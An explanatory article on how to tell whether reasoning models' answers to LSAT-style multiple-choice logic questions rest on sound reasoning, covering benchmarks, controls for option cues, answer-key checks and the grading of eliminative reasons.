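# Reliability of reasoning-model answers on multiple-choice logic questions: how to detect confident but wrong reasoning

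## Logic questions, reasoning traces and what it means for reasoning to support an answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Researchers often test such models on multiple-choice logic questions from entrance exams and score them by the share they answer correctly. The best models get nearly perfect scores. But a correct answer does not show that the written reasoning is good, and models often give fluent, confident arguments for wrong answers. To judge whether the answers are reliable, evaluators therefore have to check the reasoning too. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another, and treats the question of whether models do this as far from settled.

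### Items and question types

An item consists of a passage to reason from, a question about it, and a set of options. The answer key is the option the test-maker counts as correct. The others are distractors, which are wrong but written to look plausible. On the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for American law schools, every item has five options. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) sets the test. According to the directions in its *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions*, more than one option may conceivably answer a question, so the candidate must choose the best. A full case for an option therefore includes an eliminative reason for each distractor, which explains why that distractor is wrong.

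Question types differ in how the correct option must relate to the passage, so a reason that is good for one type can be worthless for another. In a must-be-true question, the passage must support the option. One LSAC item describes how the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907 and how engineers then replaced their rules of thumb with more rigorous mathematics. It follows that the old rules could not fully assure the safety of bridges under construction. The passage gives no evidence about finished bridges, so we cannot infer that they were unsafe for the public.

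In strengthen and weaken questions, the reader instead takes each option as true and asks how it affects the argument in the passage. The argument in another LSAC item is that a theory about supernovas is wrong because nobody has found the neutron star that the theory says the supernova of 1987 should have left. The correct option strengthens this argument by adding that instruments have detected neutron stars much farther away, which makes it less likely that the missing star was out of range.

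In a flaw question, the correct answer describes the error in an argument. Distractors often name a real kind of error that the argument does not contain. In LSAC's example, a political scientist shows that democracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for political freedom and concludes that it does not promote freedom at all. One distractor is the familiar fallacy of confusing necessary with sufficient conditions.

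Assumption questions come in two kinds that are easy to mix up. A required (or necessary) assumption is an unstated claim without which the argument fails. A sufficient assumption is a claim that, once added, makes the conclusion follow. The last type, passage comprehension, has its own section on the LSAT and tests understanding of long, complex texts. Whatever the type, an option can be true without being the correct answer, and LawHub, LSAC's preparation site, advises candidates not to pick a response simply because it is true.

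### Where the questions come from

Most of the questions used to test models were first written for people. According to LSAC, the current LSAT has two scored logical-reasoning sections of 25 or 26 items each and one scored reading-comprehension section of 27. LSAC uses a fourth, unscored section to try out new questions before they count (*Types of LSAT Questions*). This testing gives some assurance that the published answer keys are right.

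*ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) contains 6,138 logical-reasoning questions collected from websites and books. About 91% come from actual LSAT and GMAT exams (the GMAT is the entrance exam for business schools), and the rest come from practice exams. The 1,000 test-set questions fall into 17 types. Flaw questions make up 11.7%, required assumptions 11.4%, weaken questions 11.3%, strengthen questions 9.4% and sufficient assumptions 3.0%.

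Yu and colleagues shuffled the options in ReClor and deleted one distractor from each item to stay within fair use. For example, the correct answer to an LSAC item about drivers who keep their headlights on is C in the official version and B in ReClor. Anyone who grades reasoning on this item against LSAC's explanations has to match the options by their wording, and the explanation of why the deleted option is wrong no longer applies.

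LogiQA draws on the Chinese civil-service exam. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, count 15,937 entries, in Chinese and English. LogiEval is broader, with 6,235 items that Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) gathered from the LSAT, the GMAT, the Chinese civil-service exam and several other tests for *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*. More than half are textual-entailment items, in which the solver judges whether a statement follows from a text. Most of these offer three fixed verdicts instead of written distractors, so they are less useful for studying how a model eliminates wrong options.

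### Traces, summaries and explanations

A model's trace is the reasoning it writes before its answer. Its explanation is the justification the user sees with the answer, and the two can differ. Evaluators may not have access to the trace. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models and recorded how each one exposed its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and QwQ-32B, Chinese models that anyone can download and run, gave full traces, as did two small models built from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave only summaries.

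This is still true of newer models. According to OpenAI's documentation, which covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, the interface does not return the reasoning text, although developers pay for every token (word fragment) of it and a single trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Anthropic describes the text that developers see as a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". Many of its models return a summary only if the developer asks for one.

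A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out what a grader needs. Ku printed the output of all eight models on one question from the April 2025 LSAT. In the passage, a researcher denies that Massachusetts was the first government outside China to issue paper currency, in 1690, because New France had paid its soldiers in playing cards in 1685. The correct answer is the assumption that the cards were made of paper. GPT-5 picked it, but in the summary of its reasoning it rejects options C and D in half a sentence, as not providing necessary information. The full trace may have held a proper reason for rejecting each of them, or it may not have, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell. QwQ-32B's complete trace on the same question is 16,780 characters long, compared with 3,428 for GPT-5's summary, and contains long arguments about every wrong option, several of them muddled.

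### The street-lamp item

A short invented item makes it easier to see what good and bad reasons look like.

Passage: A town fitted brighter street lamps. Reported night burglaries then fell by a fifth. So the lamps deterred burglars.

Question: Which assumption does the argument require?

- (A) The new lamps cost less to run.
- (B) No other town saw burglaries fall.
- (C) The fall is not due entirely to residents reporting fewer of the burglaries that occur.
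- (D) Burglars always avoid well-lit streets.

The correct answer is C. The standard way to show this, which LSAT teachers call the negation test, is to suppose each option is false and check whether the conclusion still follows. LSAC explains one of its sample items this way. The conclusion in that item is that human ancestors lived near a now-vanished lake while it existed, and the evidence is bones found in the lake's sediment. If the bones got into the sediment only after the lake dried up, the conclusion no longer follows, so the argument requires that they were there before it dried up.

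| Option | Its negation | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| A | The new lamps do not cost less to run. | None. Running costs have no bearing on burglars. |
| B | At least one other town saw burglaries fall. | Some damage, since a wider trend might explain the fall. But the lamps may still have deterred burglars here. |
| C | The fall is due entirely to residents reporting fewer of the burglaries that occur. | Fatal. There was no real fall for the lamps to explain, and the passage has no other evidence. |
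| D | Burglars do not always avoid well-lit streets. | Little or none. Lamps that put off some burglars could still produce a fall of a fifth. |

Gentry reports in *Three Guidelines to the Logical Reasoning Negation Test* that students usually accept the idea of the test but have trouble applying it. Options B and D show two ways to misapply it. B would strengthen the argument if it were true, but its negation only weakens the argument, and the question asks for an assumption the argument requires. D looks required to anyone who negates "always" as "never", because the lamps could not have deterred burglars who never avoided well-lit streets. The correct negation is "not always", and the argument can still hold if burglars only sometimes avoid those streets.

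The word "entirely" in C also matters. An option saying that reporting played no part in the fall would be too strong, since half the fall could come from reporting and half from the lamps.

Now take two traces on this item, also invented.

Trace 1: "C is right because it mentions reporting, as the passage does. A and B are irrelevant. D is wrong because burglars do not avoid light." The model answers C.

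Trace 2: "A is just a matter of cost. The answer is certainly D." The model answers D.

Trace 1 reaches the right answer with almost no support. Sharing a word with the passage is no reason to choose an option, since A also shares "lamps" with it and D shares "burglars". The verdict on A is correct. The verdict on B is also correct, but the trace misdescribes B, because a fall in other towns is relevant, though not decisive. The reason given against D conflicts with the passage's conclusion, which would be false if burglars did not avoid light. D's actual fault is that it claims more than the argument needs. Trace 2 gives one good reason for eliminating A. It doesn't discuss B or C, and it offers no argument for D, only the word "certainly".

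### When reasoning supports an answer

Reasoning supports an answer when, taken with the passage, it gives good grounds for choosing that option over the others. This is separate from whether the answer matches the answer key, so there are four possible cases.

| | Reasoning supports the chosen option | Reasoning does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The model picks C and shows that the argument collapses without it, but survives without A, B or D | Trace 1 |
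| Wrong answer | Rare: usually a faulty key, or an item with two defensible options | Trace 2 |

An accuracy score merges the two cells in the top row and the two in the bottom row. Merging the bottom cells does less harm, because good grounds for a wrong option should be hard to find in a well-made item. If a model argues soundly for C but reports D by mistake, the case belongs with trace 2, because the reasoning does not support the option the model gave.

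The columns are harder to tell apart than the rows. The playing-card question asks for a sufficient assumption, an option that would allow the conclusion to be "properly drawn" if assumed. In its trace, DeepSeek-R1 classed it as a necessary-assumption question and checked whether the argument needed each option. It still chose the correct answer, because the claim that the cards were paper is both necessary and sufficient. Most of its reasons are sensible, but they apply to a slightly different question from the one asked.

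The mistake did not affect the answer on that item, but it could easily lead to a wrong answer on another. In one LSAC item, the argument is that writing formal poetry is not always a politically conservative act, because two progressive feminists write it. The task is to choose the statement that would make the conclusion follow, and the correct answer is that no progressive is capable of a politically conservative act. That statement is enough for the conclusion, but the argument does not need it, since some progressives might occasionally perform conservative acts even if these two poets' writing is not one. A model that applied the negation test here would reject the correct answer. A flaw in a trace is therefore worth recording even when the letter is right, because it can be a good predictor of errors on other items.

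### Good reasons, real reasons and confidence

Discussions of model reasoning often run together three questions. Is the reasoning good? Did it produce the answer? How sure is the model?

A reader can judge whether a trace supports its answer from the passage, the options and the trace itself, but cannot tell from reading alone whether the trace is faithful, meaning that its reasoning produced the answer. A model might write a flawless negation test for C after a habit, such as preferring cautiously worded options on assumption questions, had already fixed the choice. Its reasoning would then be good but unfaithful. Trace 1 could be faithful despite its poor reasoning, if a shared word really led the model to C. This is a practical concern, because when Ku switched off GPT-5's thinking phase, its accuracy on 1,037 LSAT questions fell only from 98.8% to 95.5%. The model therefore did not need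 a trace to answer most of those questions correctly, though it may still have used the trace when there was one.

People call a model "confident" in at least three senses. The model may state a high probability, such as 90%, with its answer. It may use an assured tone, like the "certainly" in trace 2. Or it may give the same answer each time it is asked the question afresh. These signs can disagree. The smallest model in Ku's study, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, got the playing-card question wrong. In its trace it wavered over the correct option ("I'm not sure") and settled on another with "I think", but its explanation to the user began with "The correct answer is (C)". Across the whole April 2025 test, this model gave the same answer all five times on only 22% of the questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5. An assured tone was evidently no sign of a stable answer in the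 small model, and even a stable answer can be wrong.

### How often the models are right

Ku gives the fullest LSAT figures. On 1,037 questions from ten past tests, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.6%, Claude Opus 4 97.9%, DeepSeek-R1 97.7% and Kimi K2 Thinking 97.2%, so each made between 12 and 29 mistakes. The two small models scored 57% and 63%, although they write traces in the same style as DeepSeek-R1, so a long trace does not guarantee accuracy.

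Those ten tests could have been in the models' training data. LSAC released the 77-question test of April 2025 after all eight models' training data cutoffs, so it is a cleaner measure. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 correctly. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 missed one each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed three. No large model did much worse on the new test than on the old ones, so memorised answers probably explain little of the result.

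The perfect score was also the best of several runs. The same model missed one question with a different prompt and three with another. Seventy-seven questions are too few to show that a model has stopped making mistakes, because a model that errs on 3.8% of such questions would still get all 77 right about one time in twenty. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have released much stronger models since, but there appear to be no published LSAT scores for them, and there would be little room for improvement.

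Other exams left models more room for improvement, at least in early 2025. The seven models that Liu, Ding and colleagues ran on LogiEval scored between 79% and 81% overall. DeepSeek-R1, one of the near-perfect models on the LSAT, got 81.4%. All seven failed on the same 18.3% of the problems. Some of those problems are no doubt hard, but others may have wrong answer keys, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which. Researchers have since built harder tests, including LogiHard and HyperLogic.

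Models now make so few errors on the LSAT itself that counting them reveals little. A dozen mistakes in a thousand questions are too few to show what kinds of mistake a model tends to make, and a difference of five or six between two models may be chance. Nearly all the evidence about how a model reasons now comes from the questions it gets right. Suppose a model scores 98% on the 1,037 questions, and one in twenty of its right answers rests on reasons no better than those in trace 1. The score would reveal the model's 21 or so wrong answers but not the 51 or so right answers with bad reasoning. Those 51 matter because there is no answer key outside an exam, so a user deciding whether to believe the model must rely mainly on its reasons.

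## Finding out how much of a score comes from the answer options

A model can sometimes pick the right option without working out the answer, because the options give it information. The correct one may be worded more cautiously than the others, or the model may try each option in turn and keep whichever fits best. Before reading any traces, evaluators can measure how much this affects the score by changing one part of each item, leaving the rest alone and comparing the results.

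| Control | What changes | What stays fixed | What a drop in score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | The passage and question disappear | The options | A fall to chance means that the options alone give little away. A smaller fall means that they contain clues to the answer. |
| No options | The model writes its own answer | The passage and question | The model needed the options to find the answer, or the marking missed good answers. |
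| Options after reasoning | The options appear only once the model has reasoned to an answer | All the wording | Seeing the options early helped the model. |
| Shuffled options | The order of the options | All the wording | The model relied on an option's position or letter. |
| "None of the other answers" | This phrase replaces the correct option | The passage, question and distractors | The model relied on recognising the correct option, and has trouble rejecting all the distractors. |

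Random guessing averages 20% on five-option questions and 25% on four-option ones, so evaluators should compare every score with the matching baseline. Scores also vary a little from run to run, and asking the unchanged questions twice shows how large a difference can arise by chance.

### Options without the passage or question

Without its passage and question, the street-lamp item has only its four answer options, which are about running costs, other towns, the reporting of burglaries and the habits of burglars. An experienced test-taker could still guess C, because it cautiously rules out another explanation ("not due entirely"), as required assumptions often do, and because the "always" in D is typical of a wrong option.

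Clues like these can be strong. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a decision tree, a simple set of branching rules, that scored almost 80% on the TruthfulQA test without using the questions.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran the options-only control on 12 models, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning before answering raised the options-only score in just 15 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations, and longer reasoning added little to GPT-5 Mini's score.

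Balepur and colleagues argue that a high options-only score is not always evidence of cheating. They read 180 traces that three models wrote when shown only the answer options for ARC items. Some traces relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated options that said something false, noticed what the options had in common, or worked out what the missing question must have been and then answered it. When a model inferred a question, it matched the real one 83% of the time if the model chose the correct option, but only 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Shallow cues were more common in traces that ended in a wrong answer.

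This evidence depends on the traces being faithful. They passed three standard checks, but Balepur and colleagues still treat them only as soft evidence.

Their argument also applies better to science questions than to logic questions. A solver who infers a missing science question can answer it from general knowledge, but the grounds for C in the street-lamp item have to come from the passage. If the passage had added that a survey of every household confirmed the fall in burglaries, its argument would no longer need C as an unstated assumption, yet the four options would be the same. So guessing the argument from the options doesn't support the answer, though it may be clever.

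The traces can also help test-writers repair a question. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine without seeing the question, because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle instead.

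Evaluators should not subtract the options-only score from the normal one. A model that scores 50% with the options alone and 98% with the full question may still have read and understood the passage on every item it could have guessed from the options.

### Questions without options

Without options, the street-lamp question has more than one good answer. A model might answer that the argument assumes extra police patrols did not cause the whole fall, which is a good answer but doesn't match C. An argument usually requires several assumptions, and the test-maker lists only one of them. So on items like this, a drop in score when the options are removed may only mean that the marker was looking for a particular assumption.

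The control works better when a question has one short answer. Evaluators can then use answer matching, in which a language model compares the free-form answer with the reference answer. *Eliminating Discriminative Shortcuts in Multiple Choice Evaluations with Answer Matching* found that this method agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another, while multiple-choice scores agreed poorly with the graders.

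*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, by Raman and colleagues, compares scores with and without answer options on 15 benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, science, economics and general knowledge. The 2025 version covers 25 open models, each with at most 72 billion parameters, and the version accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 covers 27 models. The models received the options before reasoning, only after reasoning to an answer, or not at all.

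Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 percentage points higher when they saw the options first than when they never saw them. The gap was larger still for reasoning models. Lucky guesses explain only part of it. On a four-option item, a model that can't find the answer still has a one-in-four chance of guessing it, so the score to expect with options is

expected score = 0.75 × (score without options) + 0.25.

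A model that gets 60% without options should therefore get 70% with them. The reasoning models tended to score higher than this. They worked out a wrong answer and then picked the option nearest to it in only about 23% of the cases where they were right with options and wrong without them.

Making the distractors harder is a common remedy. MMLU-Pro, for example, is a harder version of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, with ten options per question instead of four. According to the ICML version, such changes do not reliably remove the problem. This is probably because the correct answer is still on the list, so a strong model can test each option against the question. Hard distractors mainly hurt small models, which often did worse with options than without them.

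The ICML version also reports that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to the mistake it made. Test-makers often write a distractor to catch a particular error, but a model whose own answer isn't listed has to choose a letter some other way, so it may pick that distractor without having made that error. For example, a model that chooses D on the street-lamp item may have negated "always" as "never", or it may have rejected the other three options for bad reasons and chosen D because it was the only one left.

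These results don't carry over directly to the LSAT. Raman and colleagues removed questions that refer to their options, such as those containing "which of the following", and those asking "what can be concluded from the passage". They kept about 63% of the questions. Many LSAT questions are of the kinds they removed. When a question asks for the best of five options, comparing the options is part of the task, so a gap between the two scores would not by itself be a sign of cheating.

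### Options shown after the reasoning

Showing the model the options only after it has reasoned from the passage and question avoids much of the marking problem. On the street-lamp item, if the model concludes that the argument assumes reported burglaries are a fair guide to actual ones, it can match that conclusion to C when it sees the four options. If it concludes only that burglars dislike light, it will probably choose D.

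The method has two weaknesses. A model may reason soundly and then choose the wrong letter, and a reasoning model will usually start reasoning again when the options appear, which lets it use them to work out the answer. To allow for the first, Raman and colleagues counted a question as correct if the model got it right in either its free answer or its later choice. Even so, the three largest non-reasoning models did better when they saw the options from the start. Reasoning models did better on the two-stage test, but they had reasoned twice. When reasoning was switched off for the second stage in the Qwen3 models, seeing the options from the start helped them more than it helped the non-reasoning models.

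### Shuffled options

If an evaluator moves option C of the street-lamp item to the top of the list, a model that chose it for its content should choose the same sentence, now labelled A. A model that tends to pick the third option, or has memorised "C" from its training data, will get the item wrong.

Ku shuffled the answer options of all 1,037 questions from the ten past LSATs, and no model's accuracy changed significantly. GPT-5 went from 98.8% to 98.7%, and even the two small models changed by less than one point.

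Individual answers varied more than the total scores. Shuffling changed whether GPT-5 was right on only five questions, but it changed whether the smallest model was right on 308, or 30%. Of those, 150 went from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Ku attributes this to random variation, which is plausible because the same model often changed its answer when asked exactly the same question again.

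Shuffling the options detects only reliance on their position or letters. The wording of each option stays the same, so a model that relies on phrases like "not due entirely", or has memorized the text of the correct option, will score just as well as before.

### "None of the other answers"

When "none of the other answers" replaces the correct option, C, the street-lamp item's remaining options concern running costs, other towns, and burglars who always avoid light (D). To answer correctly, the model now has to reject all three. A model that treats "never" as the negation of "always" will choose D, although it might have chosen C when that was available. In trace 1, the model chose C because C mentioned reporting. Without that option, it would have only bad reasons for rejecting the others.

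*On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) tested this change on 16 models, using MMLU and a private set of exam questions. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93%, depending on the model, and several large, widely used models did worse than chance. Models trained for reasoning had much smaller drops, while model size was a poor predictor of the drop. Scores fell more on the public questions than on the private ones, which suggests the models had partly memorised the public answers.

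A model may also do badly because it is reluctant to choose "none", whatever the item. Raman and colleagues controlled for this by replacing the correct option with "none" in a quarter of four-option questions and a distractor in the rest, so a model that always chose "none" would score at chance. Most models' scores fell by 10 to 20 points when they saw these options after reasoning. When "none" was correct, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose it only 58% of the time and chose a distractor the other 42%, even though it had first reasoned without seeing any options. When "none" was wrong, the model chose it 6% of the time.

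By contrast, *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found little change in scores on logic exams. It replaced the correct option with "none of the above" on 6,235 questions and tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. No model's score fell by as much as two points, and two models' scores rose slightly. Shuffling the same questions also lowered no model's score by as much as two points.

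Newer models trained for reasoning probably account for part of the difference, but the questions may matter too. The 6,235 items appear to be those of LogiEval, many of which ask only for a fixed verdict on a statement, such as true, false or uncertain. If "none of the above" replaces the correct answer "true", a model that has decided the statement is true will easily see that it should choose "none of the above". Rejecting several plausible distractors is much harder, and the small drops don't show that models can do it reliably.

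### Compound items

LogiHard, the test that Liu, Weng and colleagues built, changes what the model must do with the options. It turns each of the four original options into a numbered statement and offers new options that combine them. More than one new option can be correct, and the model must find them all. The street-lamp item, with A to D renumbered I to IV, might become:

- (1) Only III is required.
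- (2) I or III is required.
- (3) Neither II nor IV is required.
- (4) Only IV is required.
- (5) II or IV is required.
- (6) None of the four is required.

The correct answer is 1, 2 and 3. A program can derive this from the original answer key, so nobody has to write a new one by hand. The researchers converted 539 difficult questions this way.

The twelve models scored between 52% and 74% on difficult questions in the ordinary format and between 5% and 38% on compound ones, with each model losing 26 to 56 points. Thirty graduate-level volunteers answered 30 questions in both formats, and their score fell only from 84% to 79.5%. The comparison between models and people is rough, because the models' two scores come from different sets of questions. The test was also adaptive, meaning a program chose each new question based on the model's earlier answers.

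Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from handling combinations of options. In 58% of their answers to compound items, models stopped after finding one or two correct options, although they had identified others in their traces. Accuracy was 31% when one option was correct and 12% when two or more were. Of 408 failures examined, 21% involved errors in understanding the logic and 90% involved errors in turning correct judgments into a full set of options (some had both).

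So a drop on LogiHard is not good evidence that a model got its ordinary score from clues in the options. A high score would not prove much about the model's reasons either. Anyone who knows that C is the only correct answer to the street-lamp item can solve the compound version without considering A, B or D, because "neither II nor IV" follows from that. A model that found C through a shared word could therefore get full marks, as long as it kept track of the combinations.

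### Checking the answer key

All these controls depend on the answer key being right. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) list the usual faults in published datasets: wrong labels, several correct options, ambiguous wording and missing context. They cite a study of common-sense questions in which people rated a distractor the most plausible option more than 20% of the time.

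Errors of this kind can distort the controls as well as the ordinary score. If the word "entirely" were missing from option C, the street-lamp item would have no correct answer, and a careful model would choose "none of the other answers" even when C was on the list. If a distractor can also be defended, a model may reasonably choose it once the official answer is removed. LogiHard copies any mistake in the answer key into every compound option.

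A practical way to find bad items is to start with those where several strong models choose the same option and it differs from the key. Two or more people who know the question type then answer these items without seeing the key, and say whether a second option is defensible. Test-writers' checklists, which Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber recommend, help them name the fault. Language models can help flag problems, but they make mistakes as judges, so people should make the final decision.

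The reviewers should also check a random sample of items on which the models agree with the key. Otherwise they will find only the errors that count against the models, and every correction will raise the scores. After removing or correcting bad items, evaluators need to recalculate all the control results on the same set of questions. These corrections matter most for scores near the top of the scale. GPT-5 missed 12 of Ku's 1,037 questions, so three faulty keys among those 12 would account for a quarter of its apparent errors.

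### What the controls cannot show about a trace

The controls test the score as a whole, so they can't show whether the reasoning behind a particular answer is sound. If a model's accuracy stays at 98% after shuffling and falls to 96% with "none of the other answers", position and recognition probably explain few of its right answers. Its trace on the street-lamp item could still give a bad reason for choosing C. Even if accuracy drops sharply, which suggests that the model often exploits the options, it may have reasoned well on this item.

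Running every control on a single item can still miss wrong reasoning. A model that writes trace 1 would still choose C after shuffling, because the word "reporting" moves with the option. With C removed, it could reach "none of the other answers" by rejecting B as irrelevant and D because burglars do not avoid light. Both answers would be correct, and only someone who read the trace would notice that the claim about burglars contradicts the passage's conclusion.

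## Grading the reason given for every option

A grader needs to know what a good trace would say about an option to catch an error such as trace 1's claim that burglars do not avoid light. A full case for an option includes a reason against each distractor, so a grader who read only trace 1's reasons for choosing C would miss its mistakes about B and D.

Cases where a model chooses the right option after wrong reasoning are fairly easy to find. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted* (2025) classified outputs in which a model's choice, its reasoning or both were wrong. In about 11% of GPT-4o's faulty outputs on multiple-choice questions, the model correctly chose "something else" after faulty steps. A model can choose that option simply because its mistaken result matches none of the listed answers.

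Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber propose having models explain their choice and grading the explanation too. A right choice with a poor justification would then reveal a gap in knowledge, and a strong case for a wrong option could earn partial credit. But in their format the model explains only the option it chose. Evaluators can also test its reasons for rejecting the distractors by asking follow-up questions about each option or applying a rubric to the reasoning trace.

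### How RULE asks for reasons

Both methods need a set of reference reasons, and ReClor has none. When *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) included ReClor in a benchmark, it had to leave the explanation field empty. Kawabata and Sugawara (2023), in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, paid crowdworkers to write the missing reasons. They built their dataset, RULE, in four steps:

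1. Fifty workers who had passed a reading test and a writing test took 1,200 ReClor questions and wrote one sentence per option, explaining why it was right or wrong. This produced 4,800 reasons.
2. In an alignment test, a different worker saw one reason with the question and its four options, and had to say which option the reason supported or ruled out. If the worker chose the wrong option, the reason was probably too vague, and the researchers dropped it. They kept 3,828.
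3. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, wrote a subquestion about each option, asking why it was right or wrong. The item's four reasons served as the possible answers. If one of the four had failed the alignment test, "None of the above choices" took its place.
4. Three workers answered each subquestion. The researchers kept it if at least two got it right, or if all three chose "None of the above choices", which then became the correct answer.

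The finished dataset has 943 main questions and 3,003 subquestions. Of the subquestions, 785 ask why the correct option is right and 2,218 ask why an incorrect option should be eliminated.

In this format, the street-lamp item would have up to four subquestions, all with the same possible answers:

- Running costs have no bearing on what burglars do.
- The lamps could have deterred burglars here even if burglaries also fell elsewhere.
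- If the whole fall came from under-reporting, there was no real fall for the lamps to explain.
- Lamps that put off only some burglars could still have caused the fall.

One subquestion might be "Why does the argument not require that burglars always avoid well-lit streets?" The last reason on the list is the correct answer. The list does not include trace 1's reason for rejecting D, but a model that reasoned that way might still select the correct one. RULE therefore tests whether a model can identify a good reason, which is easier than producing one.

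The strictest measure is the consistency score, the share of main questions for which a model answers both the main question and all its subquestions correctly:

consistency = (main questions answered correctly along with all their subquestions) ÷ (all main questions).

### What models of 2022 and 2023 got right

Kawabata and Sugawara tested models that predate today's reasoning models, so their results are historical. The table gives the best scores from their main results, along with the same models' other scores. The prompts for LLaMA 2 70B and InstructGPT included five ReClor questions as examples, and those for Flan-UL2 included none.

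| | Main questions | Reasons for the right option | Eliminative reasons | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 80.3% | 90.0% | 49.4% | 17.7% |
| InstructGPT | 71.8% | 88.4% | 57.1% | 18.2% |
| Flan-UL2 | 56.2% | 84.5% | 59.1% | 14.7% |
| People | 91.5% | 93.0% | 78.9% | 52.9% |

The models were almost as good as people at identifying why the right option was right, but much worse at identifying why the others were wrong. People also scored lower on the wrong options, but only by 14 points, compared with 41 for LLaMA 2. The human scores use the majority answer from three workers, so one person working alone would probably score lower.

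Accuracy on the main questions did not reliably predict accuracy on the subquestions. LLaMA 2 chose the most right answers of the three models but the fewest correct eliminative reasons. The contrast was sharper in models trained on ReClor itself. UnifiedQA, a three-billion-parameter model, got 66.8% of the main questions right but only 25.3% of the subquestions, about what guessing would give.

When InstructGPT answered the main question correctly, it identified 60.7% of the reasons for eliminating wrong options, only slightly above its overall figure. It answered all the subquestions correctly for only a quarter of the main questions it got right, while people did so for 58%.

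The low consistency scores are less bad than they seem, because the measure requires about four correct answers per item. Someone who gets each question right 83% of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right 47% of the time. At 65% accuracy, this falls to 18%. These results are close to the actual scores of people and InstructGPT, respectively, so the consistency score adds little to the separate accuracies. The score also varied somewhat with the prompt. LLaMA 2 reached 20.0% with one ReClor example instead of five, and InstructGPT reached 23.1% when the examples came from RULE.

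Asking InstructGPT to reason step by step lowered its scores slightly. Adding the human-written reason for the right option to the prompt raised its accuracy on the main questions from 72.2% to 91.4%, but adding the human-written reasons for eliminating the wrong options instead lowered it to 66.0%.

### Whether the wording was to blame

Eliminative subquestions contain a negation, which often confused language models at the time. Kawabata and Sugawara therefore ran a follow-up without the subquestions. They gave InstructGPT the passage, the main question, one option and the four reasons, and asked it to match the option to its reason. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. InstructGPT was correct for 89.7% of right options but only 31.5% of wrong ones.

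Awkward wording therefore can't explain the gap. The subquestions may even have helped, since with them InstructGPT had found 57% of the eliminative reasons. The new result may have arisen because the model tended to choose the reason for the right answer, whichever option it had to explain. A model that always chose that reason would score 100% on right options and 0% on wrong ones. It could identify the right answer without being able to identify what was wrong with the others.

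High scores on RULE are harder to interpret than low ones. Without the passage, InstructGPT's accuracy on the subquestions fell by about four points when the prompt contained no examples and did not fall when it contained five examples, while its accuracy on the main questions fell by 23 to 30 points. A model can evidently answer many subquestions by matching their wording to the reasons, without using the passage.

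Some of the reference reasons are also poor. Kawabata and Sugawara compared 50 of them with reasons written by InstructGPT and estimated that about 10% were unsatisfactory. In one published example, the argument is that a company could raise its profits by holding more staff parties in working hours, because companies with frequent social events have higher profits. The task is to choose the option that would most weaken this argument. One distractor is that such events leave employees less time for their duties. The worker who wrote the reference reason rejected this option because social events can re-energise employees, but that is a guess not based on the passage. A better reason is that the profit figures already reflect any working time lost to events.

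### Newer models

No one appears to have published RULE results for a reasoning model. Models that get nearly every LSAT question right would probably do far better than InstructGPT, but how much better is unknown, since the old results show that a model can answer accurately and still reason poorly about why the other options are wrong. The full test has fewer than 4,000 questions, so running it would take little compute. But RULE has been public since 2023, so its questions may be in newer models' training data.

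Research on elimination has mostly tested models' verdicts on the options rather than their reasons. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (Balepur, Palta and Rudinger, 2023) gave models two-option questions and asked them either to choose the right option or to reason towards the wrong one. Every model was less accurate at finding the wrong option, though the gap was smaller for large models. On ARC, GPT-3.5's answers to the two tasks were consistent 85.5% of the time, compared with 97.0% when it was asked for the right option twice.

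*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) updates this with 31 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. In one of its tests, a model lists every option it thinks is wrong. Its score is the fraction of the wrong options that it listed, or zero if it also listed the correct answer. On the street-lamp item, listing A and D would score two thirds. This scoring changed the ranking of the models more than rewording the ordinary prompt did, so it seems to measure something that accuracy doesn't. Within a model family, larger models and reasoning models were generally less likely to eliminate an option they had chosen in the ordinary test.

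But that study's questions test knowledge, and its scoring doesn't take reasons into account. Trace 1 would get full marks because it rejects A, B and D.

### A rubric for traces

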